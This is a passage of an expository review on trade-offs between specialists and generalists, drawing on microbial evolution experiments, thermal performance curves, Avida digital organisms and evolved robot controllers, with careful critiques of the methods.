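Generalists are most clearly at a disadvantage when their tasks require opposite changes to the same machinery. In *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization*, Ekkers, Tusso and colleagues (2022) chose two such tasks, growing on galactose and growing on fructose, before starting their experiment. The dairy bacterium *Lactococcus cremoris* breaks down sugar in a chain of reactions, with side branches that supply building materials for the cell. Galactose enters the chain upstream of these branches and fructose enters downstream. A cell living on fructose therefore has to run part of the chain backwards to feed the branches, while a cell living on galactose needs a large forward flow. Ekkers and colleagues predicted that no bacterium would easily become good at growing on both sugars.

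Four replicate populations grew on fructose, four on galactose and four on an equal mixture. The single-sugar populations became specialists. In all four populations on the mixture, a fructose specialist and a galactose specialist evolved and coexisted, and no generalist appeared in about 575 generations. Levins's graph predicts this outcome when the front curves inward and the rarer type has an advantage.

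Galactose specialists generally became worse than the ancestor on fructose, but fructose specialists did not become worse on galactose. Ekkers and colleagues think this may be because the ancestor, adapted to glucose in milk, was already poor at using galactose and so had little of that ability to lose.

Late in the experiment, however, one of the populations grown only on galactose produced a type that grew quickly on both galactose and fructose. It evolved from a galactose specialist, not directly from the ancestor. A fast generalist is therefore possible despite the metabolic conflict. In the mixed populations, such a type might have been hard to evolve, or the specialists might have crowded it out, so their lack of generalists may be due to their evolutionary history as well as the conflict.

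Swimming and growth compete in a similar way. In *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space*, Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues selected *E. coli* for spreading quickly through a porous material, which requires both. In rich medium the bacteria evolved to swim faster and grow more slowly, and in poor medium the opposite happened. Some organisms can avoid such a trade-off by adjusting their traits to the situation. *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off* describes this in *E. coli* selected alternately for growth and for swimming towards food.

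### Peak height against breadth

Other researchers have looked for the trade-off in the shape of a performance curve. White, Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints in temperature adaptation reinforce differences in thermal niche*, evolved two related soil bacteria for about 140 generations at 15 °C or 30 °C. *Bacillus mycoides* tolerates cold, while *Bacillus thuringiensis* prefers moderate warmth. In *B. mycoides*, lineages with a higher peak growth rate had a narrower temperature range, as expected if there is a trade-off between specialists and generalists. In *B. thuringiensis*, peak growth rate and temperature range were unrelated. When White and colleagues measured total growth over 24 hours instead of growth rate, they found no such relationship in *B. mycoides* either.

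The definition of breadth may explain part of the pattern. White and colleagues measured breadth from the temperature of peak growth down to the temperature at which growth falls to half its peak. If a lineage's peak rises from 1.0 to 1.2 while its growth in the cold stays the same, the halfway mark rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The lineage reaches that mark at a warmer temperature, so its measured breadth shrinks even though its growth hasn't fallen at any temperature.

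Competition against the ancestor gives stronger evidence of a loss. Four of the *B. mycoides* lineages that evolved at 30 °C became less fit at 15 °C, but none became detectably fitter at 30 °C. Mutation accumulation is an unlikely cause over so few generations. The mutations responsible may have improved fitness at 30 °C by too little for the test to detect. White and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that they could not fit curves to all the lineages.

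Malusare, Zilio and Fronhofer (2022), in *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, combined 47 studies of 29 species. On average, evolved populations were about 18% fitter than their ancestors or controls at the temperature where they had evolved. Studies that measured fitness at three or more temperatures showed gains at and just above that temperature and losses below it. Malusare and colleagues interpret this as the whole fitness curve shifting along the temperature scale, and they found no evidence that it narrows. There are exceptions, such as Bennett and Lenski's cold-evolved bacteria, which mostly lost fitness at higher temperatures.

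The 18 studies that used only two test temperatures showed no consistent effect, not even a gain at the home temperature. Malusare and colleagues attribute this to small numbers and the shape of the curves. If a curve's peak moves from 30 °C to 33 °C, tests at 20 °C and 25 °C will show two losses, while tests at 33 °C and 36 °C will show two gains. Many classic tests of trade-offs, including Bennett and Lenski's, used two temperatures.

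### When costs appear, and where the evidence stops

Fasanello and colleagues cite a review of 40 selection experiments, which found that trade-offs were less common after short periods of adaptation. Starting with a well-adapted ancestor probably has the same effect as running an experiment for longer, since both leave fewer mutations that help in every environment. The glucose populations do not fit this explanation, because their late losses came mainly from mutations that gave no benefit on glucose. A cost can appear much sooner when demands are strongly opposed, as it did within 600 generations with the two sugars.

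Laboratory results may not hold in nature. Malusare and colleagues found only one suitable study of plants, and much of the literature they pooled concerns *E. coli* and fruit flies. Most of the experiments measured reproduction or population growth, but wild organisms also have to survive, and survival can respond differently to temperature. The pooled analysis left out fluctuating temperatures and interactions with other species, both of which wild organisms face. Wild populations also have more genetic diversity and far more time to evolve, which is why Fasanello and colleagues suspect that no-cost generalists may be fairly common in natural yeast.

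A controller, like the microbes in the glucose experiment, can lose much more on one measure than on another. The causes of the microbes' losses are harder to apply to controllers. Mutations gradually damage a gene that a microbe no longer uses, but a controller's weights do not change unless someone trains it further. A conflict between two sugars in a cell's metabolism is not evidence that one set of weights cannot produce good gaits for two leg lengths. Engineers can also enlarge a controller or restart its training, whereas a microbial population has to build on its existing genome.

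## Measurements across species: the case of temperature

Biologists can also look for the cost of generality in existing organisms. They measure many individuals, strains or species and check whether those that perform over a wide range of conditions have lower peak performance. In this work, a specialist is an organism with a narrow performance curve, whatever its history.

Most of these measurements use temperature because a researcher can set it exactly, test the same animal at several values, and compare lizards, fish and fungi on one scale. In cold-blooded animals, temperature affects running, digestion and growth. There is also a physical reason to expect a trade-off. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up a cell's chemical reactions, need flexibility to work in the cold and rigidity to survive heat, so a single enzyme probably can't be ideal for both.

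Researchers obtain a thermal performance curve by measuring a trait such as running speed at several temperatures and fitting a smooth curve to the points. The curve gives the peak, the breadth and the optimum, which is the temperature at the peak.

### Lizards that were fast at every temperature

Huey and Hertz (1984), in *Is a Jack-of-All-Temperatures a Master of None?*, pointed out that most theorists assumed a trade-off between peak performance and the range of temperatures over which an animal performs well, but few biologists had tested it. If animals that are faster at their best temperature are slower at others, the ranking of individuals by speed should change with temperature, and the fastest lizard in the heat should be among the slower ones in the cool. If the ranking stays the same, the individuals that are fastest at one temperature are fastest at all of them, contrary to the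 assumed trade-off.

One analysis compared the sprint speeds of lizards from five populations in Israel at seven temperatures between 18 °C and 42 °C, corrected for body size. The lizards' speed rankings changed little with temperature. On a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the five populations scored between 0.69 and 0.85, and between 0.83 and 0.99 within the temperatures at which the lizards are active in the wild. Published growth rates of amoebae showed the same pattern. *Testing for temperature trade-offs in lizards* reports positive correlations between speeds at different temperatures in two lizard species, and the correlations were no weaker when the temperatures were further apart.

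Huey and Hertz offered three explanations. Some lizards may have been healthier or more motivated than others, which could hide a weak trade-off. The trade-off may involve a different trait, so that fast lizards have less endurance, for example. Or there may be no trade-off, because features such as limb proportions can make a lizard faster at every temperature.

### How overall quality hides a trade-off

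Van Noordwijk and de Jong (1986), in *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources*, gave the first explanation a general form. An organism divides the resources it acquires between competing uses, so putting more into one leaves less for the other. But organisms also differ in how much they acquire. If they differ more in this total than in how they divide it, those that put more into one use tend to put more into the other as well. In the same way, people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, although money spent on a house can't be spent on a car.

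Suppose a specialist lizard in average condition scores 100 at 34 °C and 60 at 22 °C, while a generalist scores 90 and 80. The generalist gives up 10 points in the heat to gain 20 in the cool. Now take two lizards of each type, one in poor condition, scoring 20% lower at both temperatures, and one in excellent condition, scoring 20% higher.

| Lizard | Score at 34 °C | Score at 22 °C | Share of speed kept in the cool |
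|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, poor condition | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Generalist, poor condition | 72 | 64 | 89% |
| Specialist, excellent condition | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Generalist, excellent condition | 108 | 96 | 89% |

The two lizards in excellent condition each beat the two in poor condition at both temperatures. The correlation between the two scores is +0.63, so a researcher who didn't know the lizards' condition would see no sign of the trade-off.

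Measuring breadth relative to each lizard's own peak removes part of the problem, because condition cancels out of the last column. But condition still adds variation to the peaks, so the correlation between peak and share of speed kept is −0.25 in this example. It would be −1 if all four lizards were in the same condition. In a sample of 28 animals, a researcher usually couldn't distinguish a correlation of −0.25 from chance.

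Differences in quality can also be genetic. Huey and Hertz doubted that individual condition explained the amoeba result, since the growth rates came from whole clones. Palaima and Spitze (2004), in *Is a jack-of-all-temperatures a master of none?*, raised 29 clones of the water flea *Daphnia pulicaria* at seven temperatures and calculated each clone's population growth rate from its clutch sizes and age at reproduction. The height and breadth of the growth-rate curves were weakly negatively correlated. Most correlations between fitness at different temperatures were also weak, some positive and some negative. The area under the curve differed between clones, so some were "winners" and others "losers", contrary to tolerance-curve models that assume a fixed area. A clone with many mildly harmful mutations might do badly at every temperature, and such clones could hide a trade-off just as sickly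 lizards do.

Some evidence points to a cost in a trait other than growth. Ashrafi, Bruneaux and colleagues (2018), in *Broad thermal tolerance is negatively correlated with virulence*, measured the maximum yield of 49 strains of a bacterium that infects farmed fish, at five temperatures from 17 °C to 32 °C, and then infected zebrafish with each strain. Strains that grew over a wider range of temperatures killed fewer fish. They also had lower peak yields, although Ashrafi and colleagues caution that this may be an indirect result of separate relationships between peak yield and the cold and warm limits.

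### Two estimates from one curve

In the largest of these within-species studies, *Patterns of thermal adaptation in a globally distributed plant pathogen*, Boixel, Chelle and Suffert (2022) measured the growth of 350 strains of a fungus that attacks wheat at 12 temperatures from 6.5 °C to 33.5 °C. The strains came from fields as far apart as Ireland, Tunisia and Kazakhstan. Peak and breadth had a clear negative correlation of −0.44, so variation in breadth accounts for about a fifth of the variation in peak. About 10% of the strains had both a high peak and a wide range.

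Population averages gave less support for a trade-off. Strains from Denmark had the narrowest average breadth, 12.7 °C, and strains from Israel the widest, 19.5 °C. The Danish strains had a slightly higher average peak, 0.32 per hour against 0.29, but the differences in peak between populations were small enough to be due to chance.

There is a statistical trap in correlations of this kind, because both numbers come from the same fitted curve. Boixel and colleagues fitted a quadratic:

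growth = peak − c × (temperature − optimum)²

Here c measures how sharply the curve bends. The range in which growth exceeds 80% of the peak follows from the same two numbers:

breadth = 2√(0.2 × peak / c)

If a measurement near the optimum comes out too high by chance, the fitted curve becomes taller and bends more sharply, so the estimated breadth shrinks. Suppose three identical fish would each score 8 at 20 °C, 10 at 28 °C and 9 at 32 °C without measurement error. A quadratic through those points has a peak of 10.0 and a breadth of 13.9 °C. If the middle reading for one fish is 11, its estimated peak is 11.1 and its estimated breadth is 11.1 °C. If the middle reading for another is 9.5, the estimates are 9.5 and 17.1 °C. The three identical fish then appear to show a trade-off between peak and breadth.

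Boixel and colleagues tested 12 temperatures with eight replicates at each, which should make this error much smaller. They could remove the shared error by estimating the peaks from half of the replicates and the breadths from the other half. Some of their breadths also depend on extrapolation, since the widest, 30.9 °C, exceeds the 27 °C span they tested.

The mosquitofish evidence is more vulnerable. Seebacher and colleagues made each fish swim against a current that sped up every five minutes until the fish was exhausted. Fish with higher peak speeds had narrower temperature ranges after three weeks in either cool or warm water. Breadth accounted for 28% of the variation in peak speed after the cool period and 15% after the warm one. But they tested each fish at only 20 °C, 28 °C and 32 °C, and a quadratic can fit any three points exactly, so the fit could not average out errors. They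 also had to exclude the fish that peaked above 32 °C, which were 26% of the fish after the cool period and 41% after the warm one.

Seebacher and colleagues expected acclimation, the slow adjustment of an animal's body to a new temperature, to remove the trade-off, because a fish that can shift its whole performance curve with the seasons has little use for a wide one. Instead, the fish that adjusted best to cool water had lower peaks after the warm period, which suggests that plasticity has its own drawback. However, the measure of adjustment compares a fish's speed at 28 °C after the warm period with its speed at 20 °C after the cool period. A fish that happens to swim unusually well on the warm test gets a higher warm peak and a lower adjustment score, so measurement error alone would produce some of the pattern.

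Differences in resource supply can also produce a negative correlation between peak growth and thermal breadth, without any genetic difference. In *Interactive effects of light and nutrients shape phytoplankton thermal traits*, the thermal breadth of microscopic algae ranged from 25 °C to 32 °C depending on light and nutrients, and was widest when both were scarcest. Thermal breadth was narrower when peak growth was higher. Extra warmth probably helps little when resources limit growth, which would leave a low, flat growth curve.

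### Twenty-eight species of fish

Huey and Hertz suggested that comparing species might reveal a trade-off that individual differences hide within a species. Nati, Lindström and colleagues (2016) compared 28 species of fish in *Is there a trade-off between peak performance and performance breadth across temperatures*. They used aerobic scope, the most oxygen a fish can consume minus the amount it needs at rest. This is the oxygen available for activities such as swimming, growth and reproduction. They fitted bell curves to published measurements and accounted for body mass, optimum temperature and the family tree of the species, since close relatives tend to be alike.

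Peak aerobic scope had no detectable relationship with breadth at any of the thresholds used to define breadth (60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the peak). At the 80% threshold, the estimated effect of breadth was slightly negative, but the uncertainty range included zero, so the result is weak evidence against a small cost.

Nati and colleagues left out 15 species whose data gave no usable peak. The aerobic scope of two of these hardly changed with temperature, so they may be the best generalists in the dataset. Species also differ in quality, as individuals do. Open-water fish had higher peaks than bottom-dwelling fish, and Nati and colleagues suggest that selection for an active lifestyle may outweigh the effects of temperature.

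The curves also measure different kinds of breadth. For 20 of the 28 species, the fish had acclimated to the test temperatures, so their curves include the ability to adjust. The mosquitofish curves show how a fish copes with a sudden change in temperature. A species could therefore have a cost of breadth on one kind of curve but not the other.

### A universal curve without a height

Thermal performance curves usually rise gradually and fall steeply, which the symmetrical curves in the fish and fungus studies ignore. Arnoldi, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *A universal thermal performance curve arises in biology and ecology*, proposed that most of them are stretched and shifted versions of a single shape:

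y = eˣ(1 − x), where x = (T − T_opt) / (T_c − T_opt)

Here y is performance as a fraction of its peak, T is the temperature, T_opt is the optimum temperature, and T_c is the upper temperature at which performance reaches zero. From T_opt to T_c, x goes from 0 to 1 and y goes from 1 to 0.

Biochemical reactions speed up roughly exponentially with temperature, but something else, such as damage to proteins or a shortage of oxygen, must eventually reduce performance. Arnoldi and colleagues therefore derive the formula above by multiplying the exponential by a factor that declines at high temperatures. At the optimum, the rise and the decline cancel. If the declining factor changes slowly compared with the exponential, a straight line approximates it well near the optimum, and the formula follows regardless of what causes the decline.

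They fitted the curve to about 30,000 measurements from 2,710 experiments. The data covered seven kingdoms and 39 phyla, and ranged from the growth of bacteria to the running speed of lizards. After rescaling, the measurements clustered around the predicted line. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the fit places every curve's peak and upper limit at the same two points, so the agreement elsewhere on the line is better evidence.

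The position and width of the curve depend on only two parameters, the optimum temperature and the distance from the optimum to the upper limit. The breadth, which is the temperature range where performance is above 80% of its peak, is always about 1.35 times that distance. An organism with an optimum 10 °C below its upper limit therefore has a breadth of about 13.5 °C.

The distance between the optimum and the upper limit is inversely proportional to the activation energy, which measures how steeply a reaction speeds up with temperature. Biological activation energies run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8 electronvolts. The formula predicts an optimum about 21 °C below the upper limit at the low end and about 8 °C below it at the high end.

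Raising the activation energy also tends to raise the optimum. Arnoldi and colleagues therefore predict that organisms that adapt to warmth by raising their activation energy will be more sensitive to temperature changes and tolerate a narrower range. This would be an alternative to the usual explanation, based on seasons, for why species from warm places tend to have narrower curves. However, other factors also affect the optimum, so Arnoldi and colleagues don't necessarily expect it to rise with activation energy across species.

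The universal curve is not evidence about the cost of generality, because it contains no information about peak height. Arnoldi and colleagues estimated the peak separately for each experiment and divided every measurement by it, so two lizards with the same optimum and upper limit would fall on the same rescaled curve even if one ran twice as fast. Their theory describes a trade-off between a high optimum temperature and a wide temperature range, but a species could in principle have both a wide range and a high peak.

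Other researchers dispute that the curve is universal. Kontopoulos, Sentis and colleagues, who supplied most of the data, had concluded in *No universal mathematical model for thermal performance curves* (2024) that no single model suits all traits and groups of organisms. In *Explaining the universality of biological thermal responses* (2026), Arroyo, Kempes and colleagues object that some curves are symmetrical or skewed in the opposite direction, and that their own model, based on the physics of chemical reactions, does not reduce to Arnoldi's formula.

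Even if the curve holds for many species but not all, it suggests another way to misread a correlation between peak and breadth. Nati and colleagues found that fish with higher optimum temperatures had higher peaks. If warm-adapted species also have narrower curves, a survey that ignored the optimum would find that narrow curves are taller, even if breadth itself did not lower the peak. Any global comparison would have to separate the effect of optimum temperature from that of breadth. In *Scaling laws in biological thermal performances*, Arroyo, Lopez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) say that a comprehensive analysis of correlations between thermal traits across the tree of life remains an open challenge, and they have compiled about 1,300 curves to work on it.

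## Controllers evolved in simulation

Leiby and Marx wanted to measure the effect of each mutation separately in bacteria, which is slow in a laboratory. In simulated evolution, a researcher can save every ancestor, rerun the same stretch of history and disable a program's instructions one at a time. The same methods produce controllers for simulated robots, whose bodies the researcher can change.

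### Why digital organisms lose abilities

Avida is a platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program is a list of instructions that runs on a virtual processor, and processor time plays the part of energy. A program can earn extra time, and so copy itself faster, by performing logic tasks on numbers it reads from its surroundings. One of the nine tasks, called EQU, compares two binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. Performing EQU takes at least 19 instructions.

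Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, evolved ten generalist programs in a world that rewarded nine tasks. Each performed six to nine of them, including EQU. Ostrowski then founded ten populations of 3,600 programs from each generalist and rewarded only EQU. All 100 populations became fitter in the new world, and in 95 of them the most common program performed EQU more often than its ancestor, in many cases tens or hundreds of times per lifetime. Only 7 of the 100 lost the ability to perform any other task.

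To find out why tasks disappeared, Ostrowski traced each final program back to its ancestor, identified the mutation that removed each task, and measured that mutation's effect on fitness in the EQU-only world. A beneficial mutation pointed to antagonistic pleiotropy, and a neutral or harmful one to mutation accumulation. Across all ten ancestors, 167 of the 470 mutations that removed a task (36%) were beneficial, compared with 24% of the other mutations in the same lines of descent. Beneficial mutations were therefore overrepresented among the losses, but most losses came from neutral or harmful mutations. The pattern was similar when Ostrowski tripled the mutation rate or cut it to a tenth.

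A beneficial mutation can remove a task in two ways. It may rewrite instructions that the task shares with EQU, or it may stop the program from spending processor time on a task that is no longer rewarded. Ostrowski counted both as antagonistic pleiotropy. In the second case, running the unrewarded tasks would slow a generalist down in the EQU-only world however good its EQU instructions were. The experiment had no populations that kept evolving with every task rewarded, so it explains what specialists lose but does not measure the disadvantage of being a generalist.

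Some unrewarded tasks never disappeared. All ten populations from one ancestor kept a task called OR, and all ten from another kept both OR and AND. Mutations were common enough to remove these tasks, since ten populations from the second ancestor lost every task when Ostrowski rewarded none. She then replaced each instruction in the ancestors with a blank one and checked which tasks stopped working. Populations usually kept a task if EQU also needed all of that task's instructions, because no mutation could then break the task without breaking EQU. Programs that performed EQU more often also tended to perform the surviving tasks more often. Specialising on EQU therefore preserved some breadth in these programs. Other ancestors performed the same tasks with different instructions, and their descendants lost the tasks.

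Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, tested whether shared instructions tie two tasks together permanently. They rewarded one task and took processor time away from programs that performed the other, running 100 populations for each of six combinations of tasks. In five combinations, every population lost the punished task. In the sixth, which rewarded EQU and punished AND, only 47 populations lost AND.

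The populations that had evolved with AND punished were fitter in the EQU-only world than the populations that had evolved there. They also performed EQU more often, averaging 343 times per lifetime against 261. Ostrowski and colleagues examined the mutations that removed AND in 46 of the populations and found that 32 would have been harmful in the EQU-only world, 9 neutral and 5 beneficial. Punishing AND had favored some mutations that would otherwise have been harmful, and this led to a better design that populations in the EQU-only world reached less often.

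A specialist's performance is therefore an imperfect estimate of the best possible performance in its home condition. If a population with a different evolutionary history can outperform the specialists there, a generalist that only matches them may still be well short of the best.

### A controller for sixty-four bodies

Triebold and Yaman used four simulated robots: the two-legged walker described earlier; CartPole, a cart that balances a pole; the four-legged Ant; and Walker2D, another two-legged robot that runs in a different simulator. For each robot they varied two body measurements, such as the lengths of the upper and lower leg, and made training sets of 1, 16, 25, 49 and 64 shapes, with the one-shape set producing the specialists. They ran each combination of robot and training set 30 times.

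Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The program generates a batch of candidate controllers, 23 in the case of the two-legged walker, and scores them all on one body shape.
2. It uses the scores to move the search towards better weights. The next generation practises on the next shape, and after the last shape the cycle starts again.
3. In every generation, it also tests the best candidate on all the shapes in the training set. If the average is the highest so far, it stores that candidate.
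4. If the best score stops improving for a set number of generations, it removes the shapes on which the stored controller scores more than one standard deviation below its own average.
5. When the average on the remaining shapes reaches a target, or the time runs out, it saves the stored controller. It then starts again from random weights on the shapes that it removed.

Triebold and Yaman call steps 4 and 5 evolutionary branching. All the restarts have to fit within a total of 5,000 generations.

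The method needs much less computing than scoring every candidate on every shape. With 64 shapes, each generation of the walker takes 23 + 64 = 87 tests instead of 23 × 64 = 1,472. Triebold and Yaman tested that alternative as a baseline, and it did worse on the walker after about 290,000 tests than their own algorithm did after about 170,000. But each generation selects for a single shape, so their algorithm never selects directly for breadth, and they acknowledge that its generalists are a by-product of evolving specialists. In this respect it resembles the experiments that move microbes from one environment to another.

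Triebold and Yaman publish every score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better and a published −1,482 means 1,482 points. In ordinary points, the scores on each robot's standard body were:

| Simulated robot | Weights per controller | Score on the standard body, specialist → trained on 64 shapes | Generations used for 64 shapes, relative to the specialist | Average number of controllers for 64 shapes |
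|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 121 | best possible → best possible | 1.7 times | 1 |
| Two-legged walker | 584 | falls as the training set grows | 2.2 times | 2.5 |
| Ant | 728 | 1,482 → 562 | 1.9 times | 2.3 |
| Walker2D | 246 | 2,420 → 843 | 1.5 times | 3.1 |

The generalists scored 62% lower than the specialist on the standard Ant and 65% lower on the standard Walker2D, but they could control more bodies. Across a wide range of test shapes, the share that CartPole controllers could handle rose from 37% to 69%, and the number of Ant shapes rose from 14 to 112. Walker2D controllers handled fewer than 30 shapes however they were trained. On shapes close to the training set, the median score rose from 588 to 1,998 for the Ant and from 162 to 196 for Walker2D.

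The scores on nearby shapes are less comparable than they appear, because each controller was tested on shapes in and around its own training set. Controllers trained on more shapes therefore had a larger set of nearby shapes, and the Ant specialists and generalists were tested on different sets. The wide range was the same for all controllers, so it gives better evidence of breadth.

### What caused the gap

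In CartPole, the median controller reached the maximum score at every size of training set. This suggests that a controller can be a generalist without performing worse, but the test can't distinguish between controllers that reach the maximum. Scores also varied more from run to run as the training set grew, so some generalists fell short of the maximum on the standard body.

For the other three robots, the gap could come mostly from training history. The generalist practiced each body shape about 1/33 as much as the specialist did for the Ant, and about 1/43 as much for Walker2D. Every run was limited to 5,000 generations, whether it trained on one shape or on 64 with several restarts.

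The stopping rule adds to the problem because the search ends when the average score over the training shapes reaches a target, which was 1,800 points for the Ant. A controller that scores 1,820 on 63 shapes and 562 on the standard one averages 1,800, so the search would stop without improving its score on the standard shape. The specialists also stopped early, after at most about 2,600 generations on average, since the 64-shape Ant runs took 92% more generations and were capped at 5,000. Longer runs of both searches could therefore widen or close the gap of 920 points.

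The standard Ant is also a poor body to measure on, because it sits at a corner of the training range. The training grid starts from that body and adds longer legs, so the standard body has similar shapes on only two sides. The generalist scores about 2,000 on shapes in and around its training set but 562 on the standard body, so it is probably weakest near the edge of the range. Its loss on a shape near the middle might be much smaller.

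Part of the gap may come from missing information. The controllers receive no measurement of the legs, and because they have no memory, they cannot infer leg length from how the robot responded to the last few commands. They therefore have to respond to the same sensor readings in the same way on every body.

Branching instead makes the gap look smaller. A team of two or three controllers has more weights than one specialist, and the robot needs some way to find out which controller suits its body, a step that a single generalist is supposed to make unnecessary. Walker2D generalists lost 65% on the standard body even with an average of three controllers, so an unavoidable loss is more plausible for that robot than for the others.

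The number of controllers depends on the threshold in step 4, so it is a poor measure of how many a set of bodies needs. Triebold and Yaman report that a threshold of two or three standard deviations removed fewer shapes but did not keep overall performance high, and that a smaller threshold would produce more specialists. In Kisdi's model, by contrast, a population splits in two only when the ideals are far enough apart for rare types to gain an advantage.

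Triebold and Yaman explain the trade-off as one between bias and variance. In their account, a specialist has high variance, meaning that it fits its training data too closely, and a generalist has high bias, meaning that it is too simple to fit all its data well. In statistics, though, variance is how much a learner's answers would change if it had trained on a different random sample from the same source, and the learner is tested on new examples from that source. A walker that trains on one leg length and then receives another is tested on a different source. Even unlimited practice on the first length, which would remove all sampling error, could leave it unable to walk on the second.

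The other half of the explanation is testable. If generalists fall short because their networks are too simple, larger networks should shrink the gap. Triebold and Yaman used only one network size for each robot, so their data cannot confirm this.

These doubts don't affect the practical case for their method. Evolving a separate specialist for each of 64 bodies takes about 64 times as many generations as evolving one, while their algorithm covered all 64 in about twice as many generations as one specialist needs. Another option is to evolve a specialist and adapt it when the body changes. *Impact of Morphology Variations on Evolved Neural Controllers for Modular Robots* reports that small changes to the bodies of simulated soft robots usually made their evolved controllers perform worse, but that a short further round of evolution often restored performance.

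### Which bodies to practise on, and in what order

Triebold and Yaman also compared several ways of ordering the 64 shapes for CartPole and the two-legged walker. Stepping through the grid in order, so that each shape differed only slightly from the last, gave the best results across a wide range of bodies. Random order did worse, and a random walk with large steps did worst.

Barba, Yaman and Iacca (2024), in *The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization*, studied this more closely with a simpler algorithm that does not branch. Each run ends with a single controller, so its breadth cannot come from extra networks. They did not compare these controllers with specialists, so their results concern how to train a generalist, not what a controller loses by being one.

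In one experiment with the two-legged walker, each set of runs drew new leg lengths and widths from a different probability distribution. One distribution, called Beta, mostly produced extreme shapes near the edges of the training range. On legs outside that range, controllers trained on these extremes had a median score of 36 points, significantly better than any of the others. Within the range they came last, with 219 points, about 14% below the 254 points of controllers trained on all shapes equally often. Both groups did far worse outside the range than inside it, so even the Beta controllers had gained only a little ability there.

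The order of the shapes had a less consistent effect. For the walker, stepping through the shapes in sequence scored higher than random order on the training shapes (249 points to 217), but the scores on unfamiliar shapes were too close to tell which order was better. For the Ant, random order scored higher on the training shapes (3,779 to 3,590), and sequential order scored higher on unfamiliar ones (2,375 to 2,139).

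For Walker2D, sequential order had the higher medians, but the differences could be due to chance. Barba and colleagues also report two different medians for random order on Walker2D's training shapes, 1,094 in one comparison and 1,325 in another. That gap is as large as many of the effects under study.

They also let the program choose which shapes to train on. It kept a running estimate of how useful each shape was, based on whether training on it had recently raised the average score over the whole range, and picked the more promising shapes more often. The median score was higher than with random order for all three robots, but the difference was statistically clear only for Walker2D on unfamiliar shapes, where the medians were 757 and 562 points.

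For the walker, the program favoured shapes where there was still room for improvement, not simply the hardest ones. It used one favoured shape 135 times per run on average and another shape only 61 times. For the Ant, performance improved in the favoured part of the range and fell slightly elsewhere, as would be expected on a trade-off front, although the differences were small enough to be noise.

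### When variation raises the score at home

In the experiments described so far, practising on a wider range either lowered the score on the standard body or left it unchanged. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, found cases where it raised the score. They evolved controllers for five simulated robots, including an ant and a humanoid, and repeated each experiment ten times. They kept the robots' proportions fixed and varied the robot's posture at the start of each trial and the random noise they added to every motor command.

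Variation makes evolution harder because a poor controller can outscore a good one by luck. Carvalho and Nolfi measured the problem by testing each generation twice and comparing the two rankings. On their scale, identical rankings give a signal of 100% and unrelated rankings give zero. When the joints' starting angles varied by about 0.1 radians (6 degrees), the signal was only 25% for the one-legged hopper and 3% for the humanoid. Evolution still produced good walking or hopping in every robot except the humanoid. When they reduced the variation to 0.03 radians, most of the humanoid runs succeeded too.

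The robots tolerated noise in the motor commands much better than bad starting postures. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that this is because the effects of noise build up gradually, so a robot can correct them, while a bad starting posture has its full effect immediately. As expected, controllers that evolved with strong noise were more robust to it.

In one set of runs, controllers evolved with strong noise also did better than those evolved with weak noise when there was hardly any noise. The reward in those runs included one point for every time step the robot stayed upright, so a robot that stood still for the whole 1,000-step trial could score about 1,000 points. Many of the controllers evolved with weak noise did this. Strong noise made standing still less reliable and pushed the search towards walking. The cost of generality, defined as a difference in performance, is therefore negative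 in these runs.

The specialists' search had got stuck, much as the Avida populations did when nothing pushed them off a lower fitness peak. The benefit of evolving with strong noise depends on the search getting stuck in this way. Under a second scheme that gave little or no reward for staying upright, the ants did about equally well in near-calm conditions whether they had evolved with strong or weak noise.

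Reducing the role of luck did not always help. Carvalho and Nolfi scored each controller on its average over up to ten trials and allowed the search up to ten times as many steps to accommodate the extra trials. The hopper, ant and humanoid improved, the two-legged "half-cheetah" did not, and the walker got worse. The researchers suggest that averaging over many trials favours mediocre but dependable strategies over ones that do very well in some trials and fail in others. If so, the walker became more dependable but lost some of its peak performance.

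Carvalho and Nolfi also tried raising the noise gradually, either within each trial or over the generations, and found no advantage over constant noise. This does not contradict the results on the order of body shapes, because in those experiments the range of bodies stayed fixed and only the size of the jump from one body to the next changed.

Changing a robot's body during its lifetime may also help. According to *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017), Bongard found that such changes made it easier for simulated robots to evolve a behaviour and made the behaviour more robust in new environments.

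### Dividing the work between robots

Levins's theory predicts that a mixture of specialists can beat a population of generalists when the trade-off front curves inward. Groups of simulated robots rarely evolve such a mixture without help. Montanier, Carrignon and Bredeche (2016), in *Behavioral Specialization in Embodied Evolutionary Robotics*, simulated 200 robots that fed on two resources. One gene determined which resource a robot could use, and each resource could support only half of the robots, so the whole population could survive only by splitting into two groups. Each robot broadcast its controller to its neighbours and later replaced its own with a mutated copy of one it had received, and no central program selected among the robots.

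When the two resources were in the same place, the population never split into two groups. When they were on opposite sides of the arena, it split in about half of the 50 runs if each robot chose at random among the controllers it had received. If robots always copied the highest-scoring controller, the population almost never split, and about two thirds of these populations died out when the resources were in the same place.

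Separation matters because neighbours that copy one another tend to become alike. Triebold and Yaman's algorithm avoids this by removing the bodies that are hard to control and starting a new population for them.

Specialists may do worse than generalists even when an engineer divides the task for them. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) simulated wheeled robots that had to carry objects from a source, across a slope, to a nest. A generalist makes the whole trip, or a "dropper" lets objects slide down the slope into a storage area and a "collector" takes them from there to the nest. The researchers evolved each of the three behaviours separately with one robot at a time, using 100 controllers over 100 generations.

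They then tested the best controllers in pairs, with seven objects and five minutes per trial. Two generalists together delivered more objects than any dropper paired with a collector. The worst pair combined the best dropper with one of the collectors that tied for best.

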